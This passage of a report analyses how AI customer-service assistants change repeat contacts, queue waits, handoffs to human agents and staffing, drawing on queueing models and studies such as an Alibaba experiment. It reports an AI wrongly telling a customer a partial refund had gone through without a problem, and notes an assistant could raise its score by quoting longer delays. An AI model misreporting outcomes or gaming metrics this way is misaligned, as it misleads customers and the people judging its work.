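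The time allowed for a repeat contact also varies. The suppliers described earlier wait between ten minutes and 72 hours before treating silence as success, while medical researchers often wait longer. *Patient e-Visit Use and Outcomes for Common Symptoms* (Bhargava, Gayre and colleagues, 2021) tracked further care within 72 hours and within seven days of an online consultation. The window was 14 days in *eVisits to primary care and subsequent health care contacts* (Glock, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024).

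A short window misses failures that take time to appear. If the assistant tells a customer that a refund will take ten days, the customer has no reason to complain about a missing refund until day eleven, and the contact counts as a success under a seven-day window. An assistant could also improve its score by quoting longer delays.

A long window counts some contacts about new needs as repeats. If customers have a new reason to get in touch once every 100 days on average, about 7% will do so within a week of any given contact and about 26% within a month, however well the retailer dealt with the previous problem. Matching by problem removes many of these, but not all. A 30-day window is also still open for last week's contacts, so a chart that includes them will always seem to show the repeat rate improving at the right-hand end.

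The choice of window may matter less for comparisons than for totals. A 2021 review, *Impact of Asynchronous Electronic Communication–Based Visits on Clinical Outcomes*, describes a dermatology programme in which patients who had an electronic visit made 15 specialist visits over the next 60 days, against 46 for patients seen in person. By 90 days the figures were 26 and 74. Both totals rose by more than half, but the electronic group still had about a third as many visits. This is only one programme, and the comparison would be less stable if one group's failures took longer to show up. Reporting the rate for two or three windows is an easy precaution.

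Even when contacts are perfectly linked, it is sometimes unclear whether a need is new. *Routing to Manage Resolution and Waiting Time in Call Centers* (Mehrotra, Ross and colleagues, 2012) treats a later call about the same issue as a clear sign that the earlier call did not resolve it. This is usually fair, but some calls about public benefits are harder to classify. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) describes the Missouri call centre that interviews people applying for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. An interview often reveals that the applicant must supply another document, which can mean another call about the same problem, though the interviewer may have done nothing wrong. Recipients must also have a new interview every 6 to 12 months to keep their benefits, and this is a new need even though the person, programme and category are the same.

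### How repeats add up

Suppose that people bring N problems to a service, and that each contact leads to another about the same problem with probability r. The N first contacts produce rN second contacts, which produce r²N third contacts, and so on:

N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

A shorter derivation gives the same result. Every contact is either the first about its problem or a repeat, so the total equals the N first contacts plus the repeats, which are r times the total. Rearranging gives a total of N/(1 − r).

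If 20% of contacts are repeats, 1,000 problems produce 1,250 contacts. At 30%, they produce 1,429, which is 14% more. The same ten-point rise has a larger effect when the repeat rate is already high. Going from 40% to 50% increases the total by 20%, from 1,667 to 2,000.

The result depends on how the service measures r. Suppose that 20% of first contacts lead to a second, but half of all later contacts lead to yet another, because the problems left unsolved after the first attempt are the difficult ones. The total is then 1,000 + 200 + 100 + 50 and so on, or 1,400. A manager who measured r only on first contacts would predict 1,250. Measuring r over all contacts gives 29% and the correct total.

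Mehrotra and colleagues use the same sum for a call centre whose staff differ in how often they resolve a call. They assume that customers have nowhere else to go, so every unresolved call comes back. In most businesses, r is the chance that a contact leaves the problem unsolved multiplied by the chance that the customer then tries again. If 40% of contacts fail and three quarters of those customers return, r is 30%. If the company hides its phone number so that only half return, r drops to 20% and contacts fall from 1,429 to 1,250, but solved problems also fall, from 857 to 750.

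Repeats also make calls per hour an incomplete measure of how fast staff work. Suppose one agent working alone handles five calls an hour and resolves 80% of them, while a colleague who sends an AI assistant's drafts handles six and resolves 60%. The first resolves 4 problems an hour and the second 3.6. De Véricourt and Zhou (2005), whose work Mehrotra and colleagues summarise, used this product of speed and resolution probability to decide which staff should take the next call. They modelled one type of call and several groups of staff, and tried to minimise the total time to resolve a customer's problem, including any further calls.

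They found that calls should always go first to the group with the highest product. When everyone in that group is busy, whether to pass a call to a slower group or let it wait can depend on how long the queue is, but ranking staff by the product alone gets most of the benefit. Ignoring differences in resolution can produce poor results, and Mehrotra and colleagues add that sending calls to the fastest staff could even overwhelm a call centre if those staff resolve few of them. For example, if 38 new problems arrive each hour, ten people like the first agent could settle 40 an hour and keep up. Ten like the second could settle only 36, so their queue would grow all day even though each call was shorter.

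### When the queue itself produces calls

People also call back because they never got through. *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (2013) separates these two kinds of return. A redial is a call from someone who hung up while waiting, and a reconnect is a call from someone who spoke to staff and needs to call again. If a is the share of calls abandoned, p is the chance that a caller who abandoned redials, and q is the chance that a caller who got through reconnects, then each call leads to another with probability pa + q(1 − a). This probability replaces r in the earlier formula.

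Suppose people call a line about 1,000 new problems. After an abandoned call, there is a 60% chance that the caller redials, and after an answered call, a 20% chance that the caller calls again. If callers abandon 10% of calls, the line receives 1,316 calls and staff answer 1,184 of them. If staff shortages raise abandonment to 30%, the line receives 1,471 calls and staff answer 1,029. Call volume rises by 12%, although the number of new problems is the same and staff help fewer people.

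The model keeps the chances of a redial and a reconnect fixed, no matter how long people have waited or how often they have tried. This simplifies the mathematics but is not very realistic, because somebody making a fifth attempt may be unusually determined or about to stop.

Food assistance applicants in Missouri had to keep calling because they could not get benefits without an interview and had nowhere else to get one. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and some of the people who sued the state had called ten to twenty times without getting through. Nearly half of all refusals were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, and not because the state had found the applicant ineligible. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to due process.

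Federal guidance for these call centres mentions a standard staffing formula called Erlang-A, which allows for callers who hang up but assumes that they never ring back. Daw and colleagues argue that using it leads to too few staff when most of those callers do ring back. The state had 200 to 300 people divided between several tasks, and estimated that it would need more than 400 dedicated to calls to answer 80% within two minutes. In a model that Daw and colleagues fitted to figures from the court documents, fewer new staff could achieve the same improvement if the state also made changes such as shortening calls or lengthening the period between renewal interviews. Nobody has tested this at the call centre, but the reasoning is sound, because each person who gets through stops redialling.

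An assistant could help for the same reason, provided it can complete the caller's task. If it can conduct part of the interview or accept a missing document, it removes a call and the redials that would have followed.

Returning customers can also take up space between contacts. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) studies services with limited space, such as hospital beds, and advises managers to count returning customers explicitly when setting staffing levels. This matters most when people need attention for only a small part of their stay, since they take up space the rest of the time. Similarly, if a human agent can keep only five chats open and three of those customers are looking for an order number, their chats still count toward the limit.

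### A faster average and a longer wait

All of these calculations count contacts, so a repeat that takes three minutes counts the same as one that takes a day, even though the longer one delays everybody else in the queue more. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) examines a team whose assistant drafts each piece of work using almost no human time. A reviewer checks each draft but misses some errors, which return as long repairs. The paper shows that the assistant can lower the average human time per task and still make tasks wait longer, an effect it calls the "variance wedge".

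Their main result applies the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard piece of queueing theory from the 1930s:

W = λ × E[T²] / (2 × C × (C − λ × E[T]))

W is the average time a task waits before anyone starts on it. λ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour. T is the human time one task takes, including any later repair, so E[T] is its average and E[T²] is the average of its square. C is capacity, the hours of human attention available per hour. λE[T] is the amount of work that arrives each hour, so C − λE[T] is the spare capacity. If there is no spare capacity, the queue grows without limit.

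Task length is squared because long tasks lengthen waits in two ways. When a new task arrives at a random moment, staff are more likely to be in the middle of a long task than a short one, and the long task will also have more time left to run.

Suppose one person is always on duty, so the team has one hour of staff capacity per hour. Without the assistant, every task takes exactly one hour, so E[T] and E[T²] are both 1. With the assistant, every task needs 0.4 hours of review, and 5% need eight more hours because an error escaped. The average human time, E[T], falls by a fifth to 0.4 + (0.05 × 8), or 0.8 hours. But the average square, E[T²], rises to (0.95 × 0.4²) + (0.05 × 8.4²), or 3.68, and nearly all of that comes from the 5% of tasks with escaped errors.

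If 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, the waits are:

Without the assistant: (0.5 × 1) / (2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 0.5 hours

With the assistant: (0.5 × 3.68) / (2 × (1 − 0.4)) = 1.53 hours

So the average wait triples. Including the time staff spend on the task itself, the total rises from 1.5 hours to 2.3. At 0.95 tasks per hour, however, the same calculation gives an average wait of 9.5 hours without the assistant and about 7.3 with it.

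Splitting the formula in two makes the reason for the reversal easier to see. Half of λ × E[T²] is the average work left on the job in progress when a new task arrives, counting zero when there is no such job. Dividing this by the spare capacity accounts for the other tasks already in line.

| Tasks per hour | Method | Work left on the current job | Spare capacity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
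| 0.5 | By hand | 0.25 hours | 50% | 0.5 hours |
| 0.5 | With the assistant | 0.92 hours | 60% | 1.5 hours |
| 0.95 | By hand | 0.48 hours | 5% | 9.5 hours |
| 0.95 | With the assistant | 1.75 hours | 24% | 7.3 hours |

At either rate, the assistant makes the expected work left on the current job 3.68 times as large. When the team is quiet, spare capacity rises only from 50% to 60%, far too little to compensate. When the team is nearly overwhelmed, it rises almost fivefold, from 5% to 24%, which outweighs the occasional eight-hour repair. The two methods break even at about 0.93 tasks per hour. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, where errors are more common but repairs are shorter, they break even at about 0.76.

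When more than one task arrives per hour, the person working by hand can never catch up, but with the assistant they can keep up with any rate below 1.25. At 1.1 tasks per hour, the queue stabilises only if more than 45% of tasks go through the assistant. Bartolucci and Vivo also find that if all tasks are alike, the wait is shortest when every task goes through the assistant or, if the team can keep up by hand, when none does. Real tasks differ, so this mainly shows that the case for partial adoption depends on choosing the right tasks for the assistant.

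It would be a mistake to conclude that a busy team should welcome the assistant and stop worrying about errors. The model also covers how a busy reviewer behaves. The reviewer skims each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error)

Time a reviewer spends on one draft delays every task behind it, so the same review time causes more total delay as the queue grows. This raises the threshold for how likely an error must be before a draft is checked. More drafts then pass unchecked, and the rest get less attention. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from about 11% to about 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of being wrong would be checked at the first threshold but not at the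 second.

This result is uncomfortable because it does not depend on laziness or misplaced trust. The reviewer reasonably weighs one customer's error against everyone else's delay. Bartolucci and Vivo add that a heavier load need not always raise the threshold, since the amounts of review and rework change together, but they think a higher threshold is the plausible outcome.

### How far to trust the model

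The model contains no measurements from a real workplace, and several of its simplifications affect the worked example. For instance, it treats the whole team as a single worker, so an eight-hour repair stops all other work. In a team of ten, the other nine people would keep taking new tasks, so the wait would be much shorter.

The example also assumes that the eight hours of rework come in one block. If they came back as eight one-hour jobs, scattered at random over the following weeks, the average wait at 0.5 tasks per hour would be about 14 minutes. That is less than the 30 minutes without the assistant, even though the total rework is the same. The variance wedge is therefore a bigger danger in work such as legal review or software, where one escaped error can occupy a specialist for a day. In a call centre, where most repeats are short calls, the number of repeats is probably the greater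 concern, and N/(1 − r) is the more useful formula.

The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that tasks arrive at a fixed rate however long people wait, so nobody redials, opens a second channel or leaves. Bartolucci and Vivo leave this to future work, and note that repeated contacts could keep a queue congested. They also expect the wedge to be worse when tasks arrive in bursts, as they tend to on Monday mornings or after a faulty software update.

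The data for the model is also hard to collect. Staff have to record all the time a task takes, including repairs weeks later, and the result depends heavily on rare events. A team that logged 100 assisted tasks in the example would expect five long repairs but could easily see two or eight. The team would estimate the average human time at 0.56 hours if it saw two, or at 1.04 hours, slightly worse than working by hand, if it saw eight. If another department does the repairs, or customers sort out the mistake themselves, that time may never be counted.

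### Self-service that creates calls

An assistant can also prompt contacts that nobody would have made without it. A count of repeat contacts will miss many of these, because there may be no earlier contact to link them to. Finding them requires comparing people who use the new service with similar people who do not. The best evidence of this kind comes from older forms of self-service.

Kumar and Telang (2012), in *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, studied the call centre of a large US health insurer that had given customers a website showing their policies, claims and coverage. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in calls among customers who used the website with the change among those who did not. Using the website led to 14% more calls overall. Calls fell by 29% for information that was clear and easy to find online, but rose substantially for ambiguous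 information. For example, a customer who sees that a claim is "partly covered" may call to ask which part.

*Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels* (Campbell and Frei, 2009) reports a similar finding at a large US bank. The study followed 40,027 customers who started using online banking in 2006 and matched each one, by products, balances and earlier transactions, with a customer who had signed up but never used it. The two groups had been following similar trends beforehand.

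The most active half of the online customers made 22% fewer transactions outside the online service than the comparison group, but their visits to branches rose by 9% and their calls to staff by 4%. Most of the overall fall came from the automated phone line, where transactions dropped by 59%, and some from cash machines, where they dropped by 10%. A manager could easily have misreported the 22% fall as work taken away from staff. Including online transactions, total activity rose by 28%.

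Campbell and Frei used the bank's estimates of what each type of transaction costs to calculate that an active online customer became about 18% more expensive to serve. Most of the increase came from online transactions, which were cheap but numerous, at about ten a month. The cost of branches and staffed calls together rose by about 8%. For a typical active customer, this meant roughly two extra branch visits a year and hardly any extra calls.

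The effect also faded. The increase in staffed calls fell from about 25% in the first three months to about 4% in months ten to twelve, and the increase in branch visits fell from about 16% to 5%. Part of the early rise may have come from people learning to use the service. Customers who used online banking were more likely to stay with the bank over the next three years, so the extra cost may still have been worthwhile.

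Doctors saw a larger knock-on effect when a large US health system introduced electronic visits, meaning secure messages between patients and doctors. *The Impact of E-Visits on Visit Frequencies and Patient Health* (Bavafa, Hitt and Terwiesch, 2018) covers nearly 100,000 of its patients between 2008 and 2013. Patients and doctors adopted electronic visits at different times, which made comparison possible. Electronic visits led to about 6% more visits to the doctor's office, with mixed results for phone calls and for patients' health. Doctors who adopted them accepted 15% fewer new patients each month, so some of the burden fell on people who had never sent a message.

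An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of e-Visits in Primary Care* (2016), offers several explanations. A message bypasses the receptionist and may oblige the doctor to see the patient. It may also contain too little information for the doctor to resolve the problem, or come from someone who worries about minor symptoms.

In the earlier version, when Bavafa and colleagues looked only at patients who eventually adopted electronic visits, office visits seemed to fall by about 10%, as previous research had found. When they added patients who never adopted them, the fall turned into a rise of 6 to 7%. They suspect that people tend to start sending messages when their health is already improving, and would have needed fewer appointments anyway. An attempt to correct for this produced an estimate six times as large, but too imprecise to rule out the smaller one, so the direction of the effect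 is better established than its size. A company that compares only its assistant's users before and after they try it could make the same mistake, because people usually contact a company when they have a problem and stop when it goes away.

Other medical studies are more favourable. Fourteen studies in the 2021 review of electronic visits looked at how much care patients used, with mixed results. One matched 893 electronic visits for high blood pressure with 893 in-person visits and found that the electronic group made 0.8 fewer primary care visits afterwards. In another, 90% of electronic visits for sinusitis needed no follow-up, compared with 91% of in-person visits.

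These results are more compatible with those of Bavafa and colleagues than they seem. They cover patients who had already had one kind of visit or the other, and measure how well it dealt with the problem, whereas Bavafa and colleagues measure how many visits take place once messaging is available. A message may settle a case of sinusitis as well as an appointment would, while the ease of sending one encourages people to raise problems they would otherwise have ignored, some of which will be worth a doctor's time.

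None of these percentages should be applied directly to a current AI assistant. The insurer's website could display an ambiguous claim but not explain it, whereas an assistant with access to the policy could probably answer many of the questions that made people call. But an assistant also makes it even easier to ask questions, and people may still call when its answers confuse them.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an AI assistant supervised by staff shortened chats but had little effect on the share of customers who returned about the same issue within seven days. The paper also cites an earlier study of a voice assistant that reduced complaints in some cases but increased demand for human help when it failed to recognise what callers had said. Across the Alibaba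 experiment, 43% of chats led to a repeat contact, so even a modest reduction would be valuable. If the number of people with problems (N) stayed the same and the repeat rate (r) fell to 40%, the formula N/(1 − r) implies about 5% fewer chats.

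## What reaches human agents after the assistant

A customer who comes back a week after a failed chat can be mistaken for new demand, whereas one the assistant hands off reaches a human agent within minutes, usually after explaining the problem once already. Agents then spend longer on each customer because the assistant has handled the easy problems, leaving ones that are harder on average. The assistant may also have made some of these problems harder than they were when the customer arrived, but a dashboard can't separate the two effects.

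### The assistant as a gatekeeper

Researchers who study services use the term "gatekeeper" for a first stage that solves what it can and passes on the rest. *Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020) gives the examples of a hospital emergency department, which sends some patients on to a ward, and a general enquiries desk, which sends some callers on to a complaints desk.

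Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, ask how many customers a gatekeeper should refer to a specialist. The gatekeeper is cheaper but less likely to succeed as problems get more complex, so there is a level of complexity beyond which trying is a waste. A stripped-down version shows where it lies. Let p be the chance that the assistant solves a problem, g the cost of its attempt, and s the cost of having a human agent deal with the problem. Letting the assistant try first costs g + (1 − p)s on average, and going straight to a human costs s. The attempt is worthwhile if:

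p > g / s

A company that counts only its own costs will set g close to zero, because an automated chat is cheap, and will let the assistant try everything. Suppose the company also counts customers' time, and an attempt takes three minutes of it. A human agent would need ten minutes, and the customer would spend those ten plus five in a queue, so s is 25 minutes. The assistant should then try only if it has at least a 12% chance of success.

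If a failed attempt also adds two minutes to the human conversation, because the customer has to start again, both people lose those two minutes and the threshold doubles to 24%. Even a company that cares only about staff time should now let the assistant try only when its chance of success is at least 17%.

Shumsky and Pinker also consider a gatekeeper who knows more than the firm does about how hard each problem is and how well they can handle it. A bonus tied to the share of customers referred, they show, doesn't always produce the best result for the firm, which may also have to reward the number of customers served. A containment target resembles a bonus tied to the referral rate, and the supplier who tunes the assistant and the manager who reports on it may well be working for a bonus of that kind.

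### When to stop trying

Agents can try more than one solution to most problems. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a human agent who works through an ordered list of possible solutions, each with its own duration and chance of success. After each failure, the agent can try the next solution or transfer the customer to an expert. In a warm transfer, the agent waits for the expert to become free, introduces the customer and explains the problem. In a cold transfer, the agent places the customer in the expert's queue and takes the next caller. The expert then needs longer because the agent has not explained the problem.

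A warm transfer is more attractive when an expert is free and no new customer has arrived, since the agent would otherwise be idle. As the profit from serving the next customer rises, cold transfers become the better choice in more situations. Customers who arrive at busy times are therefore the most likely to have to repeat themselves, even though the company is acting sensibly in its own interest. In a survey that accompanied the model, people preferred warm transfers even if they meant a longer wait.

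A simple rule performs almost as well as the complicated full solution. The agent makes a fixed number of attempts, which depends on the level of congestion, and then transfers. Across millions of randomly generated cases, this rule was optimal more than 95% of the time, and the average loss was under 0.01%. When Dada and colleagues added a waiting room with six places, transferring once it was half full did nearly as well as the best policy.

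A chatbot in their model has fewer options. Its time costs nothing, so it makes every attempt its developers programmed and then transfers the customer without passing on any context. The researchers cite a 2023 Deloitte report for the assumption that chatbots typically can't pass on context. That assumption is now outdated, because a current language model can summarise a conversation in seconds. The summary helps only if the company's software displays it and the human agent reads it.

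The model's most interesting result concerns staffing. In one illustration, a chatbot that settles about 30% of problems joins a service with three human agents:

| Design | Human agents | If the first attempt fails | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 3 | Cold transfer | 1.70 |
| Chatbot added | 3 | Cold transfer | 2.40 |
| Chatbot added, new policy | 3 | Keep trying | 2.70 |
| Best design | 2 | Keep trying | 2.82 |

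Without the chatbot, the company earns more when staff give up after one attempt, but with it, the company earns more when they stay with the customer until they solve the problem, which attracts more customers. So a chatbot can improve the service without cutting staff, although the most profitable design cuts one of the three jobs. A company that cut staff and kept the cold transfers would earn 2.76, slightly more than it would earn by keeping all three people and treating customers well. These are illustrative numbers, not data from a real company, but they show that the same chatbot can support a better or worse service at almost the same profit, so the choice is largely up to management.

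### Why customers avoid gatekeepers

Some easy problems will reach human agents anyway, because some customers refuse to talk to the assistant. For *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) first asked 400 people about a recent contact with a company. More than three quarters of those who used a chatbot waited less than a minute, versus a third or fewer of those who dealt with a human. But chatbots resolved only 34 to 42% of requests, while humans resolved 79 to 87%. An early version of the survey was circulating by 2023, so many of these chatbots were probably much weaker than today's.

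The researchers then ran experiments in which people chose between two ways of waiting and had to sit through some of their choices. One option was a queue followed by certain success. The other started at once but could fail, and anyone it failed then faced a queue and a second stage. Someone who only wanted to save time would have picked the second option in about 5.5 of every 11 choices.

The simplest version of the experiment had no mention of chatbots and no uncertainty, so the second option always had two stages. People chose it only 4.47 times in 11 when waits were short and 4.32 times when they were long. They preferred a longer wait in a single stage to a transfer. Adding uncertainty made the two-stage option even less popular. Labelling it as a chatbot reduced its use further only when waits were long, and even then each stage lasted only about 40 seconds.

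Separate tests found no dislike of chatbots themselves. When a chatbot and a human offered the same process with the same chance of success, 51 of 100 people chose the chatbot. This suggests that much of the resistance to assistants comes from not wanting to be screened, and that a friendlier personality is unlikely to remove it.

Telling people the average total time for each option raised chatbot use by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long. When waits were short, it helped if the chatbot said when it couldn't solve a problem instead of always suggesting something. Kagan and colleagues also estimated the effect of moving customers up the queue after a failed chat. Making their wait 10% shorter than everyone else's could save roughly 12 to 15% of staffing costs in a moderately busy service, because more people would try the chatbot first. The estimate comes from a model fitted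 to the experiments, and no company has tested it.

A later survey by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, also found customers reluctant to use chatbots. Of the 3,566 customers surveyed in February and March, only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Davison (2026), in *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*, reports from the same survey that half of customers find contacts easier when companies use generative AI, while 87% consider it essential to be able to reach a human. People may like the assistant and still want that option. But after a bad first chat, a customer could take even easy questions straight to staff. The journal version of the experiments, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, warns that companies that don't anticipate this reluctance can make poor staffing and technology decisions and end up with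 higher costs.

### How calls get longer without anything going wrong

Suppose a company receives 100 contacts a day. Sixty are easy and take a human agent four minutes each, and 40 are hard and take 14 minutes each. An assistant then settles 45 of the easy ones and five of the hard ones.

| | Before | After | After, with two extra minutes per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy contacts reaching staff | 60 at 4 minutes | 15 at 4 minutes | 15 at 6 minutes |
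| Hard contacts reaching staff | 40 at 14 minutes | 35 at 14 minutes | 35 at 16 minutes |
| Total staff time | 800 minutes | 550 minutes | 650 minutes |
| Average per contact | 8 minutes | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |

In the middle column, the average contact takes 38% longer, but no individual contact takes longer than it would have before, so a manager would be wrong to blame the assistant for the increase. Halving the number of contacts cuts staff time by only 31%.

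The last column adds two minutes to every contact that reaches staff, perhaps because customers have to repeat what they told the assistant. The average is now five minutes above its old level, with three minutes coming from the change in case mix and two from the assistant. The company still saves 150 minutes a day, and the saving would disappear only if each remaining contact took five extra minutes.

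Comparing contacts of the same type before and after only partly separates the two effects, because most types include both easy and hard contacts. If easy contacts go from four minutes to six, something other than the mix has changed. But a "refund" category contains simple and messy refunds, and the assistant will settle more of the simple ones, so the average refund that reaches staff will take longer just because the mix has changed. The same difficulty applies to longer calls at HMRC, the UK's tax authority.

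The change in mix can still strain staff. Hard contacts take up 70% of their time in the first column and 89% in the second. Someone who used to follow a difficult complaint with quick questions about opening hours may now go straight to another difficult complaint. Total workload has fallen, but each hour may be more tiring, and a company that uses the saving to cut jobs leaves the remaining staff no spare time to recover.

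### Work that the assistant adds

The simplest kind of added work comes from lost context. The customer gives the assistant an order number, then repeats it to the human agent, who looks up the order again. A wrong answer takes longer to correct. In an Alibaba transcript that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer who had paid 653 received a refund of 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through without a problem. The customer asked again where the money was. A human agent took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and arranged to pay the rest.

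A human would have had to correct that refund with or without the AI. The extra work was dealing with a customer who had just been told, wrongly, that nothing was missing. Angry customers also take longer to help. Altman and colleagues (2021), whom Wang and colleagues cite, found that customers' negative emotion adds to the load on staff and can lead to more negative emotion as a chat goes on.

To measure this added work, a company has to know how long the same customers would have taken with a human from the start. It can find this out through random assignment, which Alibaba used in 2024.

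### The Alibaba experiment

Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, had about 38,000 customer service workers. Those in the study were remote gig workers paid per chat, and just under half of their chats concerned after-sales problems. In May 2024 Alibaba developed an AI system based on a large language model that could hold a conversation and resolve standard problems by itself. Software screened each incoming chat and classed only 5.8% of those in the study as eligible for the AI. A human worker supervised each eligible chat and could take it over at any time. Two algorithms also checked for signs of frustration and for requests beyond the AI's abilities.

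The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024 and involved 647 workers. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to work with the AI, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works for Alibaba, compared how each group's results changed between the first half of August and the experiment. Their data covers 680,676 chats, 43% of which led to a repeat contact within seven days.

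| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |
| Eligible for the AI | 15% shorter | Up 2.3 points, but within the margin of error | Down 0.41 |
| Ineligible | 2% shorter | No clear change | Up 0.09 |

The paper reports a 16.8% fall for eligible chats. That figure is a difference in logarithms, which approximates a percentage change only when the change is small. The actual percentage fall is 15%.

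These results avoid the problem of case mix because the eligible chats in the comparison include every chat of that type, whether or not the AI finished it. They show faster service. The conclusion that the AI barely affected repeat contacts is less certain for eligible chats. The estimate is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about five points, and when Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

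The improvement in ineligible chats is more surprising because the AI did not handle them. Workers with the AI switched away from these chats less often and spent about six fewer seconds per chat on something else. That difference is tiny, but ineligible chats made up 94% of the total, so by a rough calculation they account for more of the overall time saved than the chats the AI handled. An evaluation of only the assistant's own sessions would have missed this benefit.

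Duration also differs from human work time because it covers the whole chat, including the part the AI handled, and workers typically had about three chats open at once. A 15% shorter chat could involve far less human time, or hardly any less if the worker was watching closely.

### When a human took over

Human workers took over more than 65% of the chats that the AI began, so its containment rate would have been under 35%. Wang and colleagues divided 11,069 of these chats into four groups and matched each chat with a similar one that a worker without the AI had handled from start to finish.

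| How the chat went | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm flagged frustration | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points, weak evidence | Down 0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

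The first two increases in duration appear in the paper as 19% and 41%, again before conversion from logarithms.

Technical handoffs, in the first row, went reasonably well. Customers spent longer in the chat but came back no more often and were just as satisfied. Handoffs after frustration went badly on every measure. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the workers, who sent fewer messages and were less proactive than after a technical handoff, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suspect that workers saw these chats as lost causes. The algorithm also tended to flag frustration late, whereas workers who stepped in on their own did so earlier and with better results.

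That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. Chats were matched on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's past performance, and the urgency and emotion in the customer's first message, but the groups depend on what happened afterwards. A chat is in the second row because the customer became frustrated, while its match only started out similar. Some of those customers would have become just as frustrated with a human, so the table probably overstates the harm the AI did in that group. For the same reason, it probably makes the AI look better than it was in the last row, which contains only chats that went smoothly enough that nobody intervened.

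The groups are still useful for seeing where the fall in ratings came from. Angry handoffs were only 9% of the chats, and when each group is weighted by its size, roughly two thirds of the fall came from chats that the AI finished alone. Those customers got an answer in about half the time and were no more likely to come back, yet they gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's style of communication. Another possible explanation is that some customers were unhappy with the answer and gave up, which would keep the repeat rate down.

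It is unclear whether handoffs take workers extra time. Workers sent about ten messages after taking over a technical handoff and about nine after an emotional one, while the average chat in the whole study contained 14 messages to the customer. This suggests the AI had already done part of the job. But the average includes the ineligible chats, which may have needed more messages, so the saving could be small.

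Alibaba's pay rules may also have mattered. For ineligible chats, workers earned a rate per chat multiplied by a quality bonus. For eligible chats, Wang and colleagues describe payment by volume alone, no matter who solved the problem. A worker who took over an angry customer from the AI would then have had little financial reason to make a special effort. The pay rules can't explain why workers tried harder after technical handoffs, which paid the same, but they would be easy to change.

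Alibaba could also have given the handoffs to specialists. They might notice frustration sooner, but Wang and colleagues point out that specialists would spend all day with customers the AI had already annoyed and might become less familiar with ordinary problems. The gains in ineligible chats came from workers who did both jobs. A sensible first step would be to keep the mixed role and trigger the frustration alarm earlier.

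The AI in this experiment dates from 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. A current one would probably finish far more than 35% of the same chats. But companies are likely to give it harder chats, so the share handed to humans may not fall as quickly as the technology improves.

### Assistants that advise human agents

An assistant can also suggest replies to a human agent, who decides what to send. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies this arrangement using data on about 5,000 customer support staff who gained access to such a tool at different times. With the tool, staff resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced staff gained the most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often.

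This arrangement has no handoff, so the customer never has to start again and the human agent still gets the easy cases. However, a person spends time on every contact, including those an assistant could have finished alone. A company with many simple, repetitive questions will probably save more staff time with an assistant that answers customers directly. For complicated or emotional problems, an assistant that advises the agent looks safer, though it also has limits. Zhang and Narayandas (2026), whose experiment Wang and colleagues summarise, found that AI help in online chats improved reply speed and customers' mood in some cases but did poorly when the company had to make up for an earlier failure.

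### What has happened to headcount

According to their leaders, most customer service departments are not shrinking fast. They should be if assistants were removing as much work as their deflection rates suggest. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 customer service leaders, 21% of whom said their organisation had cut human agents because of AI. Those organisations cut an average of 16.7% of their workforce over 18 months, which comes to about 3.5% across all the organisations surveyed, ignoring differences in size.

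The survey took place in July and August 2026, according to *Bien que l'on s'attende à ce que l'IA entraîne une réduction*, a French report on the results. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 leaders in October 2025 and found almost the same share making cuts, 20%, while 55% said they had kept staffing stable and handled more customers. The share is higher when plans are included. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% of leaders had made frontline layoffs because of AI or planned to do so by the end of March 2027.

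The 21% probably understates the effect on jobs. Gibson also reports that 45% of leaders had frozen hiring, which shrinks a department gradually as people leave. In addition, 39% were moving human agents to other parts of the business, and 71% were moving them into different roles within customer service. Some of the moves within customer service may be promotions to more interesting work, and others may be to jobs checking and repairing what the assistant does. The survey doesn't distinguish between them, and its respondents were managers, who may not notice if the remaining jobs have become more exhausting.

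Seven per cent of the leaders said they had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to within 18 months. The rehiring may have followed cuts made for reasons other than AI, so comparing the 7% with the 21% doesn't show that a third of AI-related cuts failed. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Its analyst Kathy Ross blames companies for cutting jobs based on what they expected AI to do, before they had evidence that it could handle the work.

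## Checking and repairing what an assistant produces

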